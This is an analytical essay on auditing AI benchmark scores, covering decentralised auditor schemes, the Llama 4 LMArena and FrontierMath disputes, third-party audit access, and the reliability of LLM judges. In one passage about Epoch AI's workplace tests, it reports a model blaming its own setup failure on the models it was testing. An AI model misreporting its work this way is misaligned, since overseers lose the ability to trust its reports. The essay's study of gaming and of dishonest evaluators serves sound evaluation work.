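Suppose five experts with equal deposits grade a step, so that four must support it. If 10% of experts are dishonest and always vote wrongly, and honest experts vote correctly 70% of the time, each vote is right with probability 0.9 × 0.7, or 0.63. A sound step then passes with probability 5 × 0.63⁴ × 0.37 + 0.63⁵, or 39%. The whitepaper gives 84.7% for the same case. The table applies its formula to other shares of dishonest experts, and also shows the chance that a flawed step gets four votes.

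| Dishonest experts | Sound step passes | Flawed step passes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.8% | 3.1% |
| 10% | 39.1% | 6.6% |
| 30% | 17.5% | 20.0% |

When 30% of experts are dishonest, a flawed step is slightly more likely to pass than a sound one. Larger committees would not help, because a step needs two-thirds of the votes to pass and a sound step would get only 49% on average. With 10% dishonest experts, the average would still be only 63%.

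Human experts would grade only 5% to 10% of steps, so the guarantee for a whole chain of reasoning depends mainly on the other auditors. The analysis assumes that ordinary software never makes mistakes and that LLM auditors are wrong 5% of the time. The guarantee limits how often sound reasoning fails the audit, but not how often flawed reasoning passes, which would usually matter more to someone relying on the result.

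The analysis also assumes that the auditors' mistakes are independent. Huang and colleagues recognise that several LLMs may make the same mistake, and suggest using different model families and adding correlations to the formula, but they do not recalculate the guarantee with correlated errors. If the LLM auditors shared all their errors, a committee of any size would be no more accurate than a single auditor.

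### Paying auditors to agree

Huang and colleagues also present a theorem that honest auditors will almost certainly profit and dishonest ones almost certainly lose money. In their example, an auditor earns 6 units when its vote matches the committee's verdict. When it doesn't, an auditor with the lowest reputation has a 50% chance of losing 8 units. An honest auditor who matches the verdict 70% of the time earns an average of 0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 0.5 × 8, or 3 units per step. A dishonest auditor who never matches it loses an average of 4. Huang and colleagues put the chance that an honest auditor fails to profit over a day of 1,440 steps below 10⁻⁸⁸.

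The proof assumes that a wrong vote always loses and a correct vote always wins, but neither is true in the committee of five with 10% dishonest experts. An auditor who votes against a sound step matches the verdict unless all four of the others support the step. That auditor matches it 84% of the time and earns 4.4 units on average, while an auditor who correctly votes for the step matches it only 53% of the time and earns 1.3. Voting for a flawed step loses about 2.5 units on average, so an auditor who always votes wrongly would make money if more than about 36% of the steps were sound.

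TRUST would also mix in steps whose correct verdict is already known, to catch bad auditors. Enough of these steps could make dishonest voting unprofitable, but the theorem does not include them.

The abstract reports that TRUST reached 72.4% accuracy, 4 to 18 points above the alternatives, and withstood the corruption of 20% of participants. The whitepaper does not describe the experiments behind these figures, so they can't support the guarantee. It also describes the 72.4% both as the accuracy of the auditing system and as the reliability of open models after TRUST filters out flawed reasoning, up from 45%.

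### PeerBench and the problem of conformity

Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking is Broken*, argue that AI models should sit supervised exams with secret, regularly replaced questions. Their proposal, PeerBench, relies on volunteers to supply the questions. A contributor writes a test, registers a hash of it and runs it on the models. At least three reviewers rate the test's quality from −1 to 2. When the test retires, the platform publishes the questions, answers, scores and reviews.

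A reviewer's reputation is the correlation between their ratings and the final consensus ratings, which are averages weighted by reputation. Reviewers with high reputations get priority in reviewing new tests, and the platform can remove those with low reputations. It can also take the deposits of participants who write malicious tests or systematically deviate from the consensus.

There is a reasonable case for this rule. Nobody has an answer key for the quality of a new test, and if most reviewers are careful, one who often disagrees with them is probably careless or dishonest. But the rule also penalises a reviewer who notices what the others missed.

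Suppose the consensus ratings for five tests are 2, 2, 1, 1 and 0. One reviewer discovers that the first two have wrong answer keys and rates them −1, but agrees with the consensus on the other three. That reviewer's correlation with the consensus is −0.60, while someone who copied the consensus would score 1. Reviewers can easily copy in PeerBench because they can see the other ratings of the same test. A commit-reveal protocol would hide those ratings, but reviewers would still score higher by predicting the majority's opinion than by reporting their own.

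Two changes would reduce this pressure. The platform could give reviewers some tests with known faults and judge the reviewers on whether they find them. It could also restore a reviewer's reputation if later evidence showed they were right. PeerBench already lets people flag faulty tests after publication, so some of that evidence would be available.

Reputation can also keep a poor test in use. A test's weight in the model rankings is

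0.7 × quality + 0.3 × min(2, contributor's reputation / 100)

or zero if the result is negative. If reviewers give a test an average quality of −0.5 and its author has a reputation of 200, the weight is −0.35 + 0.60, or 0.25. The test still counts towards the models' scores even though its reviewers thought it was worse than useless.

The registered hash fixes the test but does not show how the contributor chose the questions. A contributor could privately try many questions on the models and register only those that favour one developer. Wohnig and colleagues recognise this risk and say that the fairest scores would require contributors to write the tests before the models came out, and the platform to test all the models at the same time. That would delay results and require a steady supply of new questions, so the prototype tests models as they arrive.

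Their position paper calls for more research on whether participants could manipulate the incentives. It does not measure how often reviewers find faulty tests or how often honest reviewers lose reputation.

### Proof of Quality under attack

Proof of Quality is a way to decide payments in networks where computers owned by different people run LLMs for customers. Proving every computation would take too much computing power, so evaluators, which are other models or automatic metrics, score the outputs instead, and higher scores lead to higher pay.

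In *A Multi-Dimensional Quality Scoring Framework for Decentralized LLM Inference*, Tian, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested how well such scores track quality. They compared several measures with a reference score on 2,000 saved outputs from question-answering and summarisation tasks. They describe the reference only in general terms, as human ratings, a strong judge's scores or both.

A weighted mix of six kinds of evidence correlated less well with the reference (0.513) than the best single evaluator (0.754) or the median of all the evaluators (0.749). Two parts of the mix were negatively correlated with the reference overall. These were the measure of whether the output fitted the question (−0.437) and the measure based on how closely the evaluators agreed (−0.384).

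The problem came from the question-answering tasks, where evaluator agreement had a correlation of −0.553 with quality. On summaries the correlation was weakly positive, at 0.188. Evaluator agreement was therefore not a reliable sign of quality, although payment rules such as InfiCoEvalChain's use it as one.

Dropping the two misleading measures raised the mix's correlation to 0.760, only 0.006 above the best single evaluator's. The team used the same 2,000 outputs to choose which measures to drop, so a test on new outputs could easily reverse such a small lead.

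Tian and colleagues then simulated dishonest evaluators and compared four ways of combining scores: the mean, the median, a trimmed mean that discards the highest and lowest scores, and a weighted average that gradually reduces the influence of unreliable evaluators.

Suppose five honest evaluators score an output 7, 7, 8, 8 and 8, and two attackers both score it 1 to reduce the provider's pay. The attackers lower the mean from 7.6 to 5.7, but the median only from 8 to 7. If two of the honest evaluators also became attackers and scored it 1, the median would fall to 1, because attackers would have given four of the seven scores.

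In the simulations, the methods that limit outliers or adjust evaluators' influence resisted attacks best, and dropping the two misleading measures made payments more stable. The paper shows these results only in charts and does not list the attacks. Some of its tables still contain drafting notes, including one to fill in the actual models and counts. Readers therefore can't tell from the text what share of dishonest evaluators the system could withstand.

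These defences protect against a dishonest minority, but not against a mistake that most evaluators share. If five of seven evaluators give high scores to confident wrong answers, the median score will also be high. A system that gives less weight to evaluators who disagree with the rest would then reduce the influence of the two that were right.

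## Third-party audits and disputed results

In practice, a published score is more likely to be checked by one outside organisation than by a network of validators, and the developer usually decides how much that organisation can see. Two disputes from 2025 show what such checks can settle. People disagreed about which model had produced the published score, which other runs the developer had left out, and who had seen the questions beforehand, but nobody showed that the score was false in either case.

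### Llama 4 on LMArena

Meta released its Llama 4 models on April 5, 2025, and announced that one of them, Maverick, had scored 1417 on LMArena, the voting website formerly called Chatbot Arena. The score put Maverick in second place, but Meta attributed it to an "experimental chat version", which it said in a note was optimised for conversation. The model that people could download was a different version.

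LMArena could investigate because it held the answers and the votes. It published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, which showed the experimental version's long, chatty, emoji-filled replies. LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was a customised model, and it changed its rules. It also added the downloadable version to the leaderboard, where it ranked 32nd. These steps established that the experimental version had earned the score of 1417. Meta also denied a rumour that it had trained on test sets, but LMArena could neither confirm nor refute that rumour from its votes.

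Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) made a broader complaint about LMArena, which let companies test unreleased models and keep the results private. A company could therefore try many variants and publish only the best score. The paper reported that Meta had privately tested 27 variants before the Llama 4 release. In the paper's simulation, picking the best of ten variants raised the top score by about 100 points. The researchers also entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard.

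LMArena replied that any company could submit variants for testing, and that one company submitting more did not make the site unfair to the others. It also objected to the simulation, arguing that the best of ten variants may really be the best, just as the best shooter in a basketball league beats the league average mainly because he is a better shooter.

### The best of 27 variants

Both sides are partly right, and we can estimate how much of the gain is luck from the standard error of a model's score. On LMArena's scale, a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds that voters prefer the higher-rated model. For a model that wins about half its votes, the standard error is roughly 347/√n points, where n is the number of votes. With 3,000 votes, that is 6.3 points.

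Suppose all 27 variants are equally good and each gets 3,000 votes. Their scores will still differ by chance. The highest of 27 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.0 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-scoring variant should score about 13 points above its true level. The usual 95% interval around that score would contain the true level only about half the time (0.975²⁷ = 0.50).

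Every log could be accurate in showing that the winning variant ran, that visitors cast those votes, and that LMArena counted them correctly. An auditor who had only the winner's audit trail would find nothing wrong, because the problem is the 26 missing results.

If the variants differ in quality, some of the gain is real. If their true levels also have a standard deviation of 6.3 points, the top scorer would score about 18 points above the average variant, with nine points due to quality and nine to luck. With 3,000 votes each, luck alone would raise the best of ten variants by only about ten points, so a gain of 100 would have to come mostly from real differences between variants or from much smaller samples of votes. This supports LMArena's objection to the simulation.

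It doesn't answer the complaint about fairness, though. A company that tries 27 variants learns what the site's visitors like, and a variant that wins by being chattier may be no better at anything else. Scoring the chosen variant only on votes cast after the choice would remove the luck involved in picking the top scorer, but the company would still benefit from knowing what visitors like. If LMArena also published how many variants each company had tested, readers could judge how much selection there had been.

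The correction is smaller for a fixed benchmark. If 27 variants of Model X all answer the same 500 questions, much of the noise from the choice of questions shifts their scores together and doesn't affect which variant scores highest. The noise that does affect the selection is therefore smaller than the two-point standard error calculated earlier.

### OpenAI and FrontierMath

Epoch AI, the research group that re-ran GPQA Diamond, also built FrontierMath, a set of original, very hard maths problems. On December 20, 2024, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved 25.2% of them. No earlier model had solved more than about 2%. At about the same time, Epoch AI disclosed that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the funding.

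In January 2025 Epoch AI acknowledged that it should have been more open about its partnership with OpenAI. It said its contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around the time OpenAI announced o3. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions but had verbally agreed not to train on them. Epoch AI was also preparing a holdout set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive.

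Epoch AI tested the public release of o3 in April 2025 and measured about 10%, roughly 15 points below OpenAI's headline score. The gap was too large to be chance. It is about four standard errors if OpenAI used 180 problems and Epoch AI 290, as the sizes of the two versions of the benchmark suggest. But there were ordinary explanations: OpenAI had used far more computing power per problem, the two tests used different versions of the benchmark, and OpenAI had tuned the released model for everyday use. OpenAI's December chart also included a lower score, close to Epoch AI's, for a run with less computing power.

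The dispute established who had paid, who had seen the problems and roughly what the released model could do, but not whether access to the problems had helped o3. A developer can benefit from seeing a test even without training on it, for example by learning which skills to work on.

The holdout could provide evidence on this, but probably only if the benefit were large. If a model solves about 25% of the 250 other problems, its score on the 50 holdout problems would have to be roughly 13 points lower for the difference to be statistically significant.

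OpenAI's funding also helped, because expert mathematicians are expensive and the money paid for problems hard enough to be informative. Epoch AI could have avoided much of the dispute by telling contributors about the arrangement at the start and putting the ban on training in writing.

### A tie on the index and a 17-point gap at work

In 2026 Epoch AI reported two results from its own tests that seem to conflict. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmark scores into one number. For a separate project, it gave models tasks that its staff do regularly, such as designing a graphic or planning a research project, and graded the output by the standards it sets for employees. A score of 100% would mean Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model.

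*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65% in the first round. Newer versions took part in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that no model met the employee standard. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tied at the top of the index, but when people graded their work, Astra averaged 65% and Fable 82%.

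A tie on an index can hide large differences. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks down the scores of the previous versions. GPT-6 Astra had 166 overall and Fable 5.1 had 164, but Fable led by 167 to 164 in software engineering, while Astra set a record of 170 in maths. Small differences on the index also mean little. By October 23, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) listed Fable 5.1 at 166, two points higher than in Lee's breakdown.

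Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* suggests asking what someone claims about a system, what they tested, and what evidence connects the two. In one of its examples, solving olympiad maths problems doesn't show that a model reasons like an expert mathematician, who also needs common sense and adaptability. Here, the claim would be that two models with the same index score are equally useful at work. Epoch AI's results are evidence against that claim, at least for this pair of models and these tasks.

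The work tasks require abilities that most benchmarks barely test. In the October round, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with such a low token limit that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported those failures as a key finding about the models instead of a fault in its own setup. A benchmark that required only working code might have missed this mistake.

The 17-point gap does not show that Fable is better at work in general. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including law, finance and chip design, but found it weak at software engineering. They chose fields where they expect AI to be most valuable, while Epoch AI chose tasks from its own office. Both results can be right, and an employer should give more weight to the test that better resembles its own work.

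The size of the gap is also uncertain. The October round had only 11 tasks. If the November round had about as many, and the difference between the two models had a standard deviation of 25 points across tasks, the standard error of the average gap would be 7.5 points. The 95% interval would run from about 2 to 32 points. A second set of graders who weren't told the models' names could show how much of the gap depends on who did the grading.

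An average score of 65% also doesn't mean that a model can do 65% of the job. Hong and colleagues point out that the models may have met the easier criteria, and that Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every one of those outputs if a human had submitted it. They had also dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. Removing tasks that models can already do makes the remaining set harder, so its average is a poor measure of the share of Epoch AI's work that models could take over.

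### Access and the four assurance levels

LMArena and Epoch AI could check the disputed scores because they ran the leaderboard and the benchmark. Other outsiders have to ask the developer for access. In September 2026, the heads of several AI companies called for outside evaluators to work inside their firms. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on November 16. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the agreements fell short of chief executive Sam Altman's promise of employee-level access. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling a different commitment, the White House Accord.

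Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) is about how to ensure that such access produces useful results. The distinction in the title also applies to scores. Readers gain little from an evaluator who has a staff badge and permission to read every file but can't choose which runs to inspect, keep copies of the records or publish the findings. The comparisons LMArena published in the Llama 4 case were more useful to outsiders because anyone could read them.

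*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, works at AVERI, one of the evaluators in the double-blind pilot. The levels cover audits of a company's safety and security claims, but the same reasoning applies to an audit of a single score.

At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. The paper describes this level as the best of current practice and recommends it as a minimum for all developers of leading models. At AAL-2, the auditor needs more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and examines risks across the whole company. The paper recommends this level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

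At AAL-3 and AAL-4, auditors take progressively less on trust. At AAL-4, they could rule out any deception large enough to matter. According to the paper, neither level is feasible yet, for technical and organisational reasons.

For Model X, an AAL-1 audit might recount and regrade the 500 answers the developer supplied. If the developer had run the test 27 times and supplied only the best run, the auditor could easily miss the other 26. An auditor with AAL-2 access might compare the supplied run with the developer's computing records and ask staff about other attempts. Even then, the developer could have hidden a run on a separate system, a kind of deception an AAL-4 audit would have to rule out.

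*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that every finding, even one with a high level of assurance, state the conditions under which it holds and expire when they change, because a model update can make an accurate audit misleading within days. It also recommends that auditors choose their own measures instead of only checking the company's. This matters for validity because an auditor who may only check the 72% score can't add a test that would show it means less than the publisher says.

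### Independence, payment and confidentiality

Developers have a commercial interest in how evaluations turn out. Abdu and Jacobs (2026) note that the companies that make and sell AI also help design and promote its evaluations, which then serve as marketing and as evidence about whether to regulate. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* uses evaluations as marketing. It tells customers that the model can fill in forms and update customer records, then reports that the model scored 72.6% on the computer-use test OSWorld 2.0, up from 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The score may well be accurate, but OpenAI chose which tests to advertise.

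More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter to AI companies. It asks that evaluators keep full editorial control, disclose conflicts of interest and publish the terms of their access. It also asks that AI companies not own or govern evaluators or have other significant business with them, and that no payment depend on the findings.

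These conditions still allow a developer to pay a fixed fee, so an evaluator who wants another contract has a reason to avoid an embarrassing report, even if payment for the current one is guaranteed. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. It also recommends standard contract terms, so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors.

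Commissioning several audits and publishing only the most favourable inflates results in the same way as testing many variants and reporting the best. If a developer does this with five equally careful evaluations, the published score will on average be 1.16 standard errors too high. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, developers can strongly influence whether and when assessments based on non-public information appear. Registering each audit publicly before it starts would make a missing report noticeable. In its letter, the AI Evaluator Forum also asks companies to use several evaluators and let them report their disagreements.

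Evaluators that take no money from developers can still have conflicts of interest. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much AI safety work. Government testers have interests too. CAISI stated in February 2026 that it would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the international network of AI institutes. A conflict of interest doesn't make a result wrong, but it is a reason to publish enough evidence for someone with different interests to check the result.

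Epoch AI builds benchmarks, tests models and, since October 2026, audits other people's benchmarks through a programme called Benchmark Reviews, which Stewart (2026) announced in *The Epoch Brief*. An update two weeks later covered eight benchmarks. Epoch AI rated one as verified and three as flawed, and did not have enough information to judge the other four. Its roles could conflict, because some of the benchmarks it reviewed may compete with its own. It would help if another group reviewed Epoch AI's benchmarks by the same criteria.

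Developers have legitimate reasons to limit what auditors see and publish. Model weights are valuable to thieves, records may contain customers' data, and published test questions can end up in training data. Auditors can also be wrong, and a false accusation can do lasting damage. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore proposes giving companies a chance to correct factual errors, but no influence over the conclusions, and having a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive material on site. The company's board, and sometimes regulators, would get the full report, while the public would get a summary or redacted version.

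Redaction makes it harder for readers to check the auditor, so the paper proposes a body that would oversee AI auditors and could withdraw their accreditation, modelled on the PCAOB, the US board that inspects the auditors of listed companies. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that could gain business from more auditing, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions. Their views on how much auditing is needed therefore call for more caution than their argument for oversight, which can be judged on its merits.

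Demand for auditors may soon grow faster than the supply. California and dozens of countries want to make AI audits mandatory, according to News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Huo's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators, while questions remain about the field's science and independence. A legal requirement would give auditors more power to insist on access, but it could also create a market for cheap, superficial audits that still satisfy the law.

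### Official guidance for evaluators

The NAAIMES guidance for third-party evaluators includes advice that would make selective reporting easier to detect. It recommends that evaluators label each log as a debugging, development or final run, and record the settings they tried and discarded. It also recommends keeping separate logs of the model doing the tasks and the LLM judge grading them. If Model X's publisher had tried twelve prompt wordings, these records would show all twelve.

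As a rule of thumb, NAAIMES suggests using 70% to 80% of the items for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final score, with a smaller share for tuning if the benchmark is large. The smaller final set makes the score less precise. With 100 of Model X's 500 items left for the final test, the standard error would rise from 2.0 to 4.5 points.

To catch faulty servers, NAAIMES advises evaluators to check that early results are broadly consistent with the developer's or other published scores, and to investigate large differences. This could make evaluators' results less independent. Suppose a developer has published 78% for a model whose true score is 72%. An evaluator who measures 72% may look for bugs and adjust the settings until the result is closer to 78%, while one who measures 78% probably won't look for any. Evaluators can reduce this risk by running the same checks whatever the result, and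 by reporting the score they measured before making any changes.

The guidance covers automated tests of models and leaves out tests of agents and the interpretation of results. It would therefore help someone produce a sound benchmark score for Fable or Astra, but not decide whether that score predicts performance at work. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the network's next guidance will give particular attention to agents.

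AISI also summarises advice from individual members on confidentiality and cost. Canada's institute argues for as much transparency as possible about an evaluation's purpose and methods, while withholding dangerous material such as data on biological weapons. France's institute advises evaluators with little time or money to ask first which results would change a decision, and to run a quick test before a thorough one. Following France's advice, an auditor of Model X might first recount the verdicts and regrade 50 answers, then do a full re-run only if the remaining doubt could affect someone's choice.

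### Google's method for auditing LLM judges

*Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) summarises a three-part method for auditing LLM judges that Google described in October 2026. Evaluators first run the judge several times on the same output and measure how much its scores vary. They then compare its verdicts with those of human experts, using a statistic that corrects for chance agreement. Finally, they use several judges, either giving each one a single criterion, such as accuracy or tone, or having at least two models grade the same output.

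The second step is the most informative because it alone compares the judge with an outside reference. Google suggests that large variation in the first step points to an ambiguous rubric, though the server's batching or rounding may also contribute.

Giving each criterion its own judge is meant to prevent a halo effect, in which neat formatting raises the accuracy score. The layout tests described earlier can show whether separating the judges works.

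Google also suggests that agreement between models can help teams spot a decline in grading quality without immediate human review. That works only when the models make different mistakes. Suppose two judges each grade 80% of answers correctly on a pass-or-fail test, and their errors have a correlation of 0.34, the average that *SynthAVE* measured between model families. They would disagree on about 21% of answers, which people could then review. But they would both be wrong on another 9%, and comparing their verdicts would not reveal those errors. About one in eight of the verdicts they agreed on would be wrong, so people also need to check a random sample of those.
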